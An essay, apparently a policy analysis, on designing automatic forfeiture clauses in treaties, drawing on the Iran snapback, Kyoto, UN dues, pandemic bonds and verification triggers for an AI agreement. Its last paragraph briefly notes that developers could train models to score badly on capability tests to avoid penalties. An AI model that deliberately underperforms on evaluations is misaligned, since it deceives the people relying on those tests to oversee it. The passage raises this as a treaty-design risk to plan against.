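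An effect on trade is much harder to find. Davenport expected little economic impact because American sanctions had already ended nearly all the business that the deal permitted. Her prediction is plausible, but later trade figures could not easily confirm it. A war began in February 2026, Iran effectively closed the Strait of Hormuz to shipping, and the United States blockaded Iranian ports. Any of these would have affected Iran's trade far more than the restored UN sanctions.

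The arms embargo should have mattered more, since it made Iran's supply of drones to Russia illegal, but Russia doesn't accept that the embargo exists. An editorial by VOA, the US government's broadcaster, relayed the US ambassador's accusation that Russia had supplied Iran with attack helicopters in January 2026. If this is true, the embargo did not restrain one of the suppliers it was most important to restrain.

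IAEA inspectors had lost track of Iran's uranium before the sanctions returned. The agency withdrew them for their safety during the June 2025 strikes, and Iran then suspended cooperation. Cooperation had partly recovered by the time of the snapback, which put that progress at risk. Davenport (2025) reported in *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return* that Iran said it would suspend the Cairo agreement. Iran formally withdrew from the agreement on 20 November, after the IAEA's board demanded information on the uranium and access to verify it. According to Security Council Report's December briefing, *Iran* (2025), the board had also told the agency to report on Iran's compliance with the old UN resolutions.

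The strikes caused inspectors' initial loss of access, and the snapback probably helped end the Cairo agreement, which might have restored some of it. How much access the agreement would have restored is unknown. President Masoud Pezeshkian said that Iran would stay in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, despite earlier threats to leave. In September 2026 inspectors still could not verify the status of Iran's enriched uranium, including about 441 kilograms at 60% purity.

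Davenport had also warned that the snapback might push Iran and the United States back towards conflict. Five months after the sanctions returned, the United States and Israel attacked Iran, which retaliated across the region. The United States and Iran agreed to a ceasefire in April 2026 but had not reached a settlement by September. The order of events is weak evidence that the snapback caused the war, since both attacking countries had already struck Iran in June 2025, before anyone had successfully invoked the clause. At most, the failure of the September 2025 talks removed one chance to avoid the war.

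### Did the threat deter Iran?

The threat of snapback has a poor record of deterring violations. Iran kept to the deal's limits until 2019, but the prospect of trade also gave it a reason to comply, so the threat was not solely responsible. After that, Iran abandoned one limit after another while the snapback clause was fully in force. By November 2020 it had nearly twelve times the permitted amount of uranium, and by 2025 more than forty times.

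By the time Iran began breaching the nuclear deal, it had already lost much of its stake. The United States had withdrawn its share of the sanctions relief in 2018, while Iran was complying, and its sanctions also deterred companies from other countries. If the relief is treated as a hostage or deposit, one of its holders had seized it without a breach. Restoring UN sanctions could do little further damage to Iran's economy, so the threat was weak even if Iran believed it.

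Iran also had grounds to doubt that the E3 would act. They had tolerated its violations for six years, which fits Dubowitz's prediction that fear of Iranian retaliation would hold them back, and they still hoped to save the deal. Schelling's objection to discretionary threats therefore applied to the snapback too, because someone still had to choose to invoke it.

Once the E3 set a deadline, Iran made small concessions. It announced the return of inspectors to its Bushehr power plant two days before the notification and reached the Cairo agreement twelve days after it. Other pressures may have contributed, but the timing suggests that a believable threat had some influence. However, the E3 offered only a modest reward for further concessions. Iran would have had to open its bombed sites and negotiate with the United States, which had just attacked it, in return for six months during which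 the E3 could threaten it with the same sanctions again.

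## Deciding how large the stake must be and when removing discretion helps

When Iran broke the limits of the nuclear deal, it had little left to lose and good reason to think that the E3 would hold back from triggering snapback. A drafter has to worry about both problems, because the threat of forfeiture deters a party only if the loss would matter to it and it expects the penalty to be imposed.

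### The basic condition

Let G be what a party gains from a breach, S the value it places on its stake, and q the chance that all five decisions go against it. Its expected loss from a breach is q times S, so the threat deters it when

G < q × S.

In the example of the three fishing states from the first section, suppose that Corvia could earn $10 million by trawling the spawning ground and that its deposit is three times that, $30 million. If each of the five decisions has an 80% chance of going against Corvia, the chance that all five do, and that it loses the deposit, is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. The expected loss is then $9.8 million, which is less than the gain, so Corvia sends out its boats. If the clause removes one decision, the expected loss rises to $12.3 million and Corvia keeps its boats in port.

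| Decisions left to people | Chance of losing the stake | Expected loss on a $30 million stake | Smallest stake that deters a $10 million gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 33% | $9.8 million | $30.5 million |
| 4 | 41% | $12.3 million | $24.4 million |
| 3 | 51% | $15.4 million | $19.5 million |
| 2 | 64% | $19.2 million | $15.6 million |
| 1 | 80% | $24.0 million | $12.5 million |

In this example, a deposit of $31 million would have worked just as well as removing a decision. Removing a decision matters more when the parties cannot increase the stake, or when one decision is much less likely than the others to go against the offender. Removing a decision that goes against the offender 80% of the time raises q by a quarter, while removing one that does so 10% of the time raises it tenfold. With Iran, the decision least likely to go against the offender was Security Council approval, which the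 snapback clause removed. The least likely remaining decision was to start the process, which the E3 put off for years.

The condition assumes that Corvia's government knows the odds, cares only about the average result and values the deposit at its full amount. A government that expects to lose the next election may care little about a loss that its successor will bear. The most doubtful assumption is that the five decisions are independent, meaning that the outcome of one doesn't make the others more or less likely. Ardal buys its gas from Corvia, which would affect its willingness to complain, approve the penalty and renew it.

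Suppose that in half of all years other governments are hostile to Corvia and every decision goes against it, while in the other half they are friendly and each decision has only a 60% chance of going against it. The average for each decision is still 80%, and the average expected loss rises to $16.2 million, which looks safer. But Corvia knows which kind of year it is. In a friendly year its expected loss is only $2.3 million, and removing one decision raises that to just $3.9 million. The drafter would have to remove three of the five before the loss exceeded $10 million. Since governments can choose when to cheat, a drafter should work out q for the moment that suits the offender best, and may find that removing a single decision adds very little deterrence.

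### False alarms

A larger deposit also has a cost for a party that keeps the rules, because it might lose the deposit by mistake. Let V be what the agreement is worth to Corvia each year, compared with having no agreement, and let f be the chance in any year that Corvia loses its deposit although it did nothing wrong. In an average year a law-abiding Corvia gains V and loses f times S. The agreement is worth keeping only if

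V > f × S.

If V is $1 million and a false alarm happens once in fifty years, a $30 million deposit costs Corvia an average of $0.6 million a year, so it still gains from the agreement. With a $60 million deposit, false alarms would be no more frequent, but each would cost twice as much. The average cost would rise to $1.2 million a year, and Corvia would do better outside the agreement.

The two conditions set a floor and a ceiling for the deposit, which must be at least G divided by q, here $30.5 million, and at most V divided by f, here $50 million. If false alarms came once in twenty-five years, the ceiling would fall to $25 million and no deposit would meet both conditions. False alarms also weaken the threat, because a party that might lose its deposit anyway gains less by complying. Strictly, then, the floor is G divided by the difference between q and f, here $32.5 million.

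Removing a committee's discretion also makes false alarms more likely, because the committee sometimes spares innocent parties as well as guilty ones. The effect depends on how well it can tell them apart. If a committee confirms 80% of correct findings but only half of mistaken ones, removing it doubles the false alarms. The drafter can then use a smaller deposit, about $27 million, but Corvia's average yearly loss from false alarms still rises from $0.65 million to $1.08 million, which is more than the agreement is worth to it.

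If a council voted according to friendship and confirmed 80% of all findings, correct or mistaken, removing it would lower the necessary deposit from $32.5 million to $26 million and leave the yearly cost of false alarms at $0.65 million. So a drafter should remove decisions that depend on who the accused party's friends are and keep those that depend on evidence. The snapback clause followed only half of this rule, because it removed a political vote but also let a complainant act on its own unchecked belief about a breach.

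### Punishing without proof of cheating

*Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) models a cartel that must enforce its bargain on poor evidence. Members can't see how much the others produce. They see only the market price, which may fall because somebody overproduced or because demand was weak. If the price drops below an agreed trigger, they start a price war, in which every member produces as much as it would without a cartel. This cuts all their profits for a fixed period, after which they go back to colluding. Members keep to the agreement when the extra profit from producing a little more is no greater than the added risk of setting off a price war multiplied by what the war would cost them.

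In this model nobody ever cheats, and every member can work that out. Members still fight a price war whenever demand is weak enough, because cheating would be profitable if they ignored low prices. Green and Porter give an example with numbers close to Porter's estimates for the American railway freight cartel of the 1880s, in which a price war starts about once a year and lasts ten weeks.

A group can therefore tolerate frequent undeserved punishment if each punishment is short. Permanent forfeiture could not work with an error rate anywhere near that high. With one false alarm a year, a $30 million deposit would make sense for Corvia only if the agreement were worth more than $30 million a year to it.

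Porter showed in related work that a cartel also does better when its members give up some profit in normal times, because they are then less tempted to cheat and need fewer and shorter price wars to sustain the agreement. A treaty can likewise demand less, for example by ignoring short incursions into the spawning ground.

Alternatively, the drafter can demand stronger evidence and raise the stake to compensate. Suppose that extending the limit from 48 hours to four days halves the chance of catching Corvia but cuts false alarms to one in five hundred years. The deposit must then be about $62 million, but false alarms cost Corvia only about $0.12 million a year. A large stake that is hard to trigger can therefore cost an innocent party less than a small one that is easy to trigger, although persuading a finance ministry to deposit $62 million may be difficult.

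### Deliberately weak enforcement

Some breaches are hard to prevent because a government comes under sudden pressure at home. A surge of imports, for instance, may threaten an industry that can decide an election. A chapter of Downs and Rocke's *Optimal Imperfection* explains the weak enforcement of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the forerunner of the World Trade Organization, as a way to cope with such pressure. In their model, states punish a violation for a limited time instead of forever. The less sure governments are about their domestic politics, the shorter the punishments they choose, and they accept less cooperation as a result.

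Rosendorff and Milner (2001), in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, propose a different remedy, an escape clause with a fee. A government may openly break the rule for one period, pay a penalty agreed in advance, and then return in good standing. In their model, each government learns every period how strong the pressure to break the rule is, and it escapes only when breaking the rule is worth more than the fee. If the fee is too low, governments escape all the time, and if it is too high, a government under severe pressure abandons the agreement altogether.

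Trade practice offers some support for the first half of that claim. A country that accuses a foreign exporter of dumping (selling at unfairly low prices) can raise tariffs without providing the compensation that GATT's ordinary escape clause requires. Countries used this route more than two thousand times between 1970 and 2001. Rosendorff and Milner present such facts as consistent with the model and leave a proper test to others.

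A fee also helps because outsiders can't easily see how much pressure a government is under. Bagwell and Staiger (2005) build their analysis around this private knowledge in *Enforcement, Private Political Pressure, and the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade*. A government is less likely to exaggerate its troubles if it has to pay a fee than if it only has to make a speech.

A fee makes sense when the other parties can tolerate an occasional breach. A year of higher tariffs, for example, does limited damage. But Rosendorff and Milner note that the Strategic Arms Limitation agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union had no such escape clause. This makes sense, since neither side would have accepted a fee in exchange for letting the other build missiles without limits for a year. Our fishing states could charge a modest fee for a boat that drifts into the fishing ground with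 a dead engine and reserve forfeiture for fishing there. That would also reduce the harm from the most likely false alarm.

### Settling after the breach

Once Corvia's trawlers have emptied the spawning ground, taking its deposit won't bring back the fish. Schelling saw this weakness in threats, and in 1977 the economists Kydland and Prescott described it in government policy more generally. A government may declare that it will never build flood defences for houses on a flood plain, to discourage building there. But builders know in advance that once the houses exist, protecting them will be the sensible policy.

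An automatic clause stops any one party from sparing the offender, but all the parties together can usually still waive it. Whether they want to depends largely on where the stake goes. If the bank would destroy Corvia's $30 million, Corvia would pay anything up to $30 million to prevent that, and Ardal and Brenna would gain from accepting any payment. If they split the difference, Corvia pays $15 million and its expected loss from a breach halves to $4.9 million. Removing one decision raises that loss only to $6.1 million, so in this case the power to settle reduces deterrence by more than removing the decision increases it.

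If the deposit goes to Ardal and Brenna instead, they have no reason to accept less than $30 million, so a settlement saves Corvia nothing. Voting rights and facility access are harder to transfer at full value. If Corvia's access is worth $30 million to Corvia but only $20 million to the others, both sides would gain by settling for about $25 million.

In a 1989 study of renegotiation, the economists Farrell and Maskin looked for punishments that the parties would not jointly want to cancel. Such a punishment must leave the injured party at least as well off as forgiveness would. For example, the offender might keep cooperating for a time while the victim takes advantage of that cooperation. Paying a deposit to the victims has the same effect, but it also gives them a motive to allege breaches that never happened, as the first section described. Changing the size of the stake can't fully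 remove this trade-off.

Green and Porter show that no firm gains by quitting a price war alone, but this solves only part of the problem. All the firms would earn more if they met in the second week and called the war off "just this once". If they expect to do that, the threat of a price war deters them much less.

Rosendorff and Milner report that states seldom retaliate for treaty violations, partly because the parties often settle before any penalty applies. A settlement is a good outcome if the offender has changed its policy and compensated the victims, but a bad one if the offender expected lenient terms from the start. The number of settled trade disputes doesn't show how many were of each kind.

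Leaving some room to renegotiate may also be wise. Hammond and colleagues recommend research on commitments that AI agents could renegotiate fairly when circumstances change, because rigid commitments can do great harm when they rest on a mistake. A treaty could let the parties cancel a forfeiture if they can prove that no breach took place, but forbid them to cancel it in return for payment. The parties might still agree to claim that a real breach never happened, so a third party would have to certify the proof.

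### Leaving the agreement

A party that still holds its stake can refuse to pay and leave, losing only the future value of the agreement. Suppose the agreement is worth $1 million a year to Corvia, which values each year's benefit at 95% of the previous year's. All future benefits are then worth $19 million today (0.95 divided by 0.05, times $1 million). In the simplest version of Rosendorff and Milner's model, with no escape clause, losing that sum is the only deterrent, so cooperation lasts only if the largest possible gain from cheating is smaller. If Corvia has only promised to pay $30 million after a breach, it will leave rather than pay more than $19 million. Money already deposited with a bank avoids this limit, provided that Corvia can't get it back by leaving.

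Under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, the stake consisted of rights inside the agreement. Each industrialised country had an emissions allowance for 2008 to 2012. A negotiating text from the UN climate convention (UNFCCC, 2000) listed "automaticity" among the proposed principles for enforcement. The rules in *Procedures and mechanisms relating to compliance under the Kyoto Protocol* (UNFCCC, 2005) came fairly close to it. Reports by expert reviewers could start a case without a complaint from any government. A country over its limit had a hundred days after the review to buy spare allowances from others, a kind of cure period. If it was still over its limit and a committee, the enforcement branch, found it in breach, the branch had to apply a fixed penalty.

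Under that penalty, the country lost 1.3 tonnes of its next allowance for every excess tonne, so an excess of 100 million tonnes would reduce that allowance by 130 million. It also had to submit a plan for getting back on track, and it could not sell allowances until the branch restored its right to do so. The rules left no discretion over whether to start the process or which penalty to apply, but finding a breach still required a vote. A country could also avoid the deduction by refusing to take part in the next period, because it would then have no allowance to deduct from.

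Canada had promised to cut its emissions to 6% below their 1990 level (Toronto Star, *Hitting Bottom*, 2011) but was far from meeting that target. On 12 December 2011, its environment minister, Peter Kent, announced that Canada would leave the Kyoto Protocol. Kent said that staying would force Canada to spend about $14 billion on foreign carbon credits (Curry and McCarthy, 2011). This sum was the cost of complying late and included no fine.

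The treaty required only one year's notice. On 15 December 2011 Canada gave notice that it would withdraw, effective 15 December 2012, about two weeks before the end of the period that the target covered (United Nations, *Canada*, 2011). The enforcement branch could judge Canada's total emissions only after that period. In April 2012 Canada's chief negotiator told the compliance committee that further talks had little value, because Canada would no longer be a party "when compliance is assessed".

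*Canada's withdrawal from the Kyoto Protocol* (2014), a note by the UNFCCC secretariat, records this letter. The secretariat doubted that the branch could have enforced anything beyond a declaration of non-compliance. Suspending Canada from trading would have been pointless because it had already lost access to the trading system when it left. Most of the penalty would have taken away things a country gives up anyway when it leaves.

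Kyoto is weaker evidence that harsh penalties drive countries out, because Canada would probably have left even without the 1.3-for-1 rule. According to IISD (2011), Kent said Canada's withdrawal formalised what his government had been saying since 2006, that it would not implement the protocol. He also complained that the treaty did not bind the United States or China.

Canada left before the finding that would have created its debt, and a drafter can at least prevent a repeat of that timing. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, withdrawal ends future duties but leaves intact any obligation "created through the execution of the treaty" beforehand. The secretariat could not say with confidence what that meant for Canada. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea states more clearly that a departing country still owes the financial obligations it built up while it was a party.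 A forfeiture clause could copy that wording, but it would cover only debts that arose before the exit, so the parties also need either yearly findings or a notice period that outlasts the final review.

A state can also avoid the penalty by never joining. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, simulated a race in which developers could promise to take safety precautions. Only those who broke a promise faced a penalty. Developers who did not promise went unpunished, but most of those willing to promise dropped their own precautions when they met a developer who had not. Some developers promised and then cheated when penalties were weak. With effective penalties, developers who kept their promises and punished cheats did well at intermediate levels of risk, where safety was best for the group but individual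 developers were tempted to skip it.

Han and colleagues also found that punishing everyone for taking risks did harm when the risk was low, because it suppressed faster work that was worth the risk. That conclusion depends on their assumption that a disaster wipes out the reckless developer's own winnings but harms nobody else. If others could get hurt, leaving non-members unpunished would look much less attractive.

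### Forfeiting the stake in parts

Once a party has lost its entire stake, the clause gives it no further reason for restraint. If Corvia loses its whole deposit over one night's fishing, the clause no longer deters it from fishing for the rest of the season. The E3 had a similar problem after September 2025, because they had already used the one large penalty the clause provided. The usual solution is to divide the stake and forfeit only part of it for each breach, so that the offender still has something to lose.

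Dividing the deposit carelessly makes matters worse. If the clause splits Corvia's $30 million into three parts of $10 million, Corvia can expect to lose only $3.3 million for each breach while gaining $10 million, so it will commit all three. To deter two separate breaches of that size, with all five decisions in place, the deposit needs two parts of $30.5 million each.

Forfeiting the deposit in parts works better when breaches differ in seriousness. Deterring a brief incursion worth $2 million takes a forfeit of only $6.1 million. A deposit of about $37 million could lose that amount after one such incursion and still be large enough to deter a $10 million breach. A false alarm over a short incursion would also cost Corvia about $6 million instead of the whole deposit, and the inspectors would have time to discover a faulty transponder before more was at risk. Green and Porter mention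 a similar refinement for their cartel, in which the length of a price war could depend on how far the price fell.

For a continuing breach, the clause can provide for gradual forfeiture. If Corvia loses $1 million for each day its boats remain in the fishing ground, after ten days it can still save the remaining $20 million by calling them home.

The parties can also make part of the loss recoverable. Under the Kyoto rules, a country that had lost the right to sell allowances could regain it by showing that it would meet its next target, and the enforcement branch had to restore the right once the country had met that target. The hope of recovery gives an offender a reason to improve, but it also weakens the original threat. If Corvia expects to get half of its deposit back, its expected loss from a breach falls from $9.8 million to $4.9 million.

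Each extra part of the stake brings back some of the decisions that the clause was meant to remove, because somebody has to find each new breach and judge how serious it was. An offender can also test the limits with small breaches that each gain it more than it forfeits. The stake still runs out eventually, so the drafter should keep the largest part for the breach that the other parties fear most.

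## Defining the breach and choosing who finds that it has occurred

A deposit of the right size deters Corvia only if somebody can tell whether its boats fished in the spawning ground. A forfeiture clause must define its trigger and specify who decides whether it has occurred. The trigger can be a fact that anyone can check, such as an unpaid sum, a finding by a named person or body, such as a president or a team of inspectors, or a party's own belief that another party has broken the agreement, as when the E3 alleged "significant non-performance" by Iran.

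A count leaves the least room for favouritism, but it covers only what the drafter thought to count. A named body can deal with cheating that nobody foresaw, if it is willing to act. A government that acts on its own belief can move fastest and use secret intelligence, but the other parties may have no reason to trust it.

### Unpaid dues at the United Nations

Each of the UN's 193 members owes a yearly contribution. Under Article 19 of the UN Charter, a member whose arrears reach two full years of contributions loses its vote in the General Assembly. The Assembly may make an exception if the member could not pay for reasons beyond its control. The penalty applies without anyone having to complain or approve it. According to China Daily (2026), the Secretary-General's spokesman told reporters in January 2026 that it is "not a decision of the Secretary-General".

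For small debtors, the clause works almost as mechanically as its wording suggests. The Secretary-General sends the Assembly a list of the members over the limit, with the smallest payment that would bring each back under it. The United Nations list of February 2025 had nine names, and the Republic of the Congo could have recovered its vote for $11,454. The Assembly had made an exception to let one of the nine, São Tomé and Príncipe, vote anyway. A later list from Guterres, for the session that opened that September, had four names. By February 2026 the number was back to nine, including Venezuela, according to Report's *Venezuela, eight other countries lose voting rights at UN General Assembly* (2026).

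The clause failed against a large debtor in 1964. The Soviet Union, France and about a dozen other countries had refused to pay for peacekeeping in the Middle East and the Congo. EBSCO's *Crisis in U.N. Financing Emerges Over Peacekeeping Expenses* explains that the quarrel arose because the Security Council had not fully approved those operations. The International Court of Justice had advised in 1962 that the costs were expenses of the organisation, which members had to share. The debtors rejected that advice, so the dispute was over whether the sums counted towards their arrears, not over the arithmetic.

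The United States, which then supplied 37% of the UN's operating budget, threatened to cut its contributions drastically if the Assembly did not apply Article 19. Moscow replied that it would review its attitude to the UN if punished, and Time described most other members as terrified of a Russian walkout. So the Assembly stopped voting, which meant nobody had to rule on whether the Soviet delegate could vote. According to the UN record of the session, members had an understanding that they would raise only matters they could settle without objection.

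The Assembly adjourned in February 1965 and met again in September, when it agreed, once more without a formal vote, to spare the debtors. Until then, the threat had blocked all substantive business that needed a vote, according to a newspaper report of the time, *Non-Paying U.N. Members Absolved*, in Papers Past. The US State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* records that the American secretary of state, Dean Rusk, told the British ambassador that Washington would concede that Article 19 "cannot be applied at this time". But he wanted the United States to be able to choose which operations to pay for, as the French and the Soviets did.

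The United States has since used that freedom. In casquebleu's 2025 blog post *Is the U.S. at risk of losing its vote at the UN?*, the former UN official Eugene Chen writes that the country has withheld some of its dues since 1980. It owed about $3.9 billion at the end of September 2025. Chen expected the debt to pass $5.3 billion in 2026 and thought a payment of around $1 billion might be enough for the country to keep its vote in 2027. In August 2026 he told Reuters, in The Jerusalem Post's *US plans $725 million payment towards large UN debt*, that he still thought the United States would probably lose its vote in January if it paid nothing more.

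The United States did pay more in September 2026, when the UN received $725 million for its regular budget and $102 million for peacekeeping, according to Arab News' *US pays $725 million to UN, easing its debt dispute* (2026). The UN's spokesman said that the United States was no longer at risk under Article 19 in 2027, the Thai news site RYT9 (2026) reported. At the end of September the country still owed $1.31 billion to the regular budget and $2.95 billion for peacekeeping, according to the Congressional Research Service's *United Nations Issues* (2026), which add up to $4.26 billion. Chen's rough estimates imply a limit of about $4.3 billion, so the country seems to have paid little more than it had to.

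The vote may not have been the only reason for the payment. An American official had said that any money would depend on UN reforms, and President Trump was about to address the Assembly. Losing the vote would also have mattered less to the United States than to most countries, because Article 19 does not affect a permanent member's vote and veto in the Security Council. Still, the United States had cut its funding for much of the UN system, yet it paid $827 million shortly before the clause would have applied to it.

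The case also shows how a party can evade a numerical limit. A member knows exactly how much it can owe without triggering the clause, so it can stay just under the limit and remain almost two years behind forever. The clause works if the other parties want to prevent members from falling two years behind, but the limit is wrong if they want members to pay on time. A drafter should assume that a reluctant party will do whatever the number permits, and choose a number that the others could live with permanently.

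### Deaths, weeks and borders in the pandemic bonds

A count can also miss the event it was meant to catch. In 2017 the World Bank sold $320 million of pandemic bonds. Investors earned high interest, but would lose some or all of their money to poor countries if an epidemic met numerical conditions. For both Ebola and coronaviruses, these included at least 250 deaths, at least 20 of them in a second country, a wait of twelve weeks from the start of the outbreak, and a number of cases that was still growing.

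The Ebola epidemic that began in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2018 killed more than 2,200 people, but the bonds paid nothing because almost all of the deaths were in that one country. When the World Health Organization declared Covid-19 a pandemic on 11 March 2020, the twelve weeks had not yet passed, and the firm that did the calculations confirmed only in mid-April that the disease had met the growth condition. The scheme then released about $196 million, after the virus had reached most of the world.

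Nobody cheated. The conditions protected investors from losing their money over a small or local outbreak, a fair concern that a law-abiding Corvia shares about false alarms. But requiring several conditions at once quickly excludes real cases. If a serious epidemic met each of four conditions nine times out of ten, independently of the others, it would meet all four only about 66% of the time. The second-country condition did the most damage because it depended on where people died, although the money was meant to help contain the disease before it spread.

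### Leaving the finding to an official

American law requires the president to cut off most aid, arms sales and government credit to any country outside the five recognised nuclear powers if he determines that it has exploded a nuclear device. India and then Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, and President Clinton made the required finding within two days of each country's first test that month. He had little choice, because both governments had announced their tests and seismographs around the world had recorded them. The law also gave him no power to waive the sanctions.

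Congress soon loosened the sanctions on India and Pakistan. American wheat growers were about to lose sales to Pakistan, so in July 1998 Congress exempted credit for farm exports. In October it let Clinton waive most of the other sanctions for a year, and in 1999 it gave the president a lasting power to waive them. George W. Bush lifted what remained in September 2001, when he wanted both countries' help after the attacks on New York and Washington. The finding had triggered the sanctions as the law intended, but Congress could rewrite the penalty when it began to hurt American voters. A treaty is safer from this if amending it requires the consent of every party, including those harmed by the breach.

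The evidence is usually less plain than a nuclear explosion, and the official can then decline to decide whether a breach has occurred. Congress has for decades barred most aid to a government after a military coup removes an elected leader. In July 2013 the Egyptian army removed the elected president, Mohamed Morsi. The United States was giving Egypt about $1.3 billion a year in military aid and did not want to stop. The Obama administration concluded that the law did not require it to decide whether Morsi's removal was a coup, and it declined to decide, though it never argued that the removal was not a coup. It later withheld some of the aid as a policy choice that it could reverse at any time.

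A drafter can close that gap by giving the official a deadline and stating what happens if it passes without a decision. Asking for a narrower finding also helps. The official would have found it far harder to avoid answering "Did soldiers detain the head of government, and was he still out of office after thirty days?" than "Was this a coup?"

Who finds that a breach has occurred matters as much as how the breach is defined. IAEA inspectors reported Iran's breaches years before the agency's board, which is made up of governments, referred the country to the Security Council. Inspectors' careers and reputations depend on measuring correctly, while ambassadors on a board take instructions from their governments. If a forfeiture clause requires a finding, the technical staff should make it, with no confirmation by the board.

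### Leaving each party to judge for itself

Article 16 of the Covenant of the League of Nations, the forerunner of the UN, probably has the most automatic language of any major treaty. A member that went to war in breach of the Covenant was "ipso facto" (by that very fact) deemed to have committed an act of war against all the other members, who promised to cut off trade and financial relations with it immediately. No committee or council had to find a breach or approve the response.

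But Article 16 did not say who would decide whether a member had gone to war in breach of the Covenant. In 1921 the League's Assembly resolved that each member should decide for itself, and that a breach did not in itself create a state of war but only entitled the other members to treat it as one. An automatic duty thus became a separate choice for each of some fifty members. When Japan occupied Manchuria in 1931 without declaring war, the members did not apply the article.

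League of Nations members applied the Covenant's sanctions clause after Italy invaded Ethiopia in October 1935. About fifty governments agreed within days that Italy had broken the Covenant, so parties can agree on a breach even when a clause relies on each one's judgement, at least when an invasion is open and the victim is a fellow member. The sanctions then failed to stop Italy. They left out oil, which Italy needed most, and the members dropped them in July 1936, after Italy had conquered Ethiopia.

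Ninety years later, a similar design appeared in the 28-point draft peace plan for Ukraine that the United States put to Kyiv in November 2025. If Russia invaded again, all global sanctions would return and Russia would lose the other benefits of the deal. Ukraine would lose its American security guarantee if it fired a missile at Moscow or St Petersburg "without cause". A council under President Trump would monitor the agreement, but the draft did not specify who would decide whether an incident was an invasion or whether a missile had been fired without cause.

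Both questions invite dispute. In 2014 Russia took Crimea with soldiers who wore no insignia, and at first it denied that they were Russian. Governments had also imposed their sanctions separately, so each one that had lifted them would have had to judge the incident and restore them itself, and the European Union's members would have had to agree unanimously. Ukraine and its European allies objected to much of the plan, and negotiators soon replaced it. The 20-point version that President Volodymyr Zelensky made public in December 2025 still provided for sanctions to return if Russia invaded.

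Governments like to judge for themselves whether a breach has occurred because they are reluctant to let anyone else commit them to a burdensome response. This is reasonable when the response is war. The argument is weaker when the stake is already in a bank, because the penalty can then take effect without any government having to do anything burdensome.

### What inspectors could count in an AI agreement

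The breach that members of a shared AI project would fear most is probably one state secretly using what it learns from the project to train a rival model. Few people would see this happen, so the trigger could instead be something that usually accompanies secret training, such as heavy use of computing power or missing chips. It could also be a state's refusal to allow inspections, or a finished model's capabilities.

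| Trigger | How well inspectors could measure it in 2026 | Who could certify it |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute above a limit | Fairly well from inside the data centre, poorly from outside | Inspectors with access to the chips and their logs |
| Chips unaccounted for | Fairly well for new chips, poorly for those sold before tracking began | A registry that checks makers' sales records against counts on site |
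| Refused inspection | Very well, if the clause lists the sites and sets a time limit | The inspector at the gate |
| Capability above a threshold | Poorly, with errors in both directions | A panel of testers from several countries |

**Training compute** is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). Most proposals for an AI treaty rely on it, according to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025). Models that take more compute to train tend to be more capable, and the chips that supply it are physical objects made by a few companies. But the thresholds for regulation in the reviewed proposals range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold difference.

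The most detailed recent plan, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². The ban would have covered DeepSeek-R1, a leading Chinese model from early 2025 whose training used roughly four times the compute limit.

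A compute limit such as 10²⁴ operations is harder to check than a debt to the UN, because nobody can tell from a finished model how much compute went into it. Developers publish so little that Scher and colleagues could make confident estimates for only some well-known models. Experts also disagree about what to count. A developer could train a model to just under the limit, declare it finished, and then improve it with a second round of training. To prevent this, the limit would have to apply to all the compute that went into a model and its predecessors combined, much as Article 19 covers unpaid dues from earlier years.

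The limit would also go out of date. Suppose better methods cut the compute needed for a given level of ability to a sixth each year. Two years after the signing, a run just under 10²⁴ FLOP would produce a model that would have needed 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP at the start, well above the ban. Scholefield and colleagues review one proposal for the parties to meet every year to adjust the threshold and another to revise it every couple of months.

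Each revision of the limit brings back a political decision. If revisions need everyone's consent, a state that plans to cheat can block them, but if a majority is enough, it can lower the limit until a rival's existing work becomes a breach. A treaty formula that lowers the limit every year would avoid both problems, though the limit would be wrong whenever progress was faster or slower than the drafters had guessed. I would accept that error in a forfeiture clause, provided that a training run that was lawful when it began stays lawful.

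Scher and colleagues would also track the chips themselves. Under their plan, no one could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, together they reach 10²² FLOP in a week and need about two years to reach 10²⁴. But twenty-five such clusters, each within the rule, could together reach 10²⁴ in about a month if their owner could link them efficiently. A state could therefore evade the cap by keeping many clusters just under it, much as UN debtors evade Article 19 by staying just under its threshold.

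Chipmakers' records could show where new chips go. The plan relies on intelligence agencies, police, power consumption and whistleblowers to find chips already sold, so any starting inventory would have gaps. Even without cheating, a state with a million chips and records that were 99.9% accurate would have a thousand unexplained chips, enough for more than sixty clusters of the permitted size. A clause strict enough to catch a secret project would therefore also punish careless bookkeeping. Missing chips don't prove cheating, just as Iran's missing uranium doesn't prove that Iran moved it to a weapons programme. They are better grounds for an inspection, with a cure period in which the state can find them, than for immediate forfeiture.

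Refusing an inspection is the easiest of these breaches to establish, because nobody has to prove what was in the building. The breach occurs if inspectors arrive at a listed site and are not inside within, say, 48 hours. The penalty for refusal must be at least as large as the one for the worst breach that inspectors could find there, because otherwise a guilty state would refuse and accept the smaller penalty.

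If the breach is refusing an inspection, states would test that definition by letting inspectors into the lobby but not the machine room, or by delaying their visas. The clause should specify what inspectors must be able to see and treat a late visa as a refusal. Innocent states also have reasons to refuse. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that verification could leak sensitive information, and a rival might demand entry to a military site because it expected a refusal. The parties could agree on the list of sites in advance and let a state with real secrets to protect satisfy inspectors in another way.

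A threshold for what a model can do is the trigger closest to the danger that the parties care about, but it is also the least suitable. Scholefield and colleagues report that small changes in a test's wording can change a model's score considerably, and that nobody can foresee every dangerous ability. The British government's AI Security Institute has said that such tests cannot certify a system as safe. A high score can also mislead, since a model that answers biology questions well may still be unable to help an amateur make a weapon. And a developer that would lose its stake over a high score has a strong incentive to train its model to do badly on the tests.

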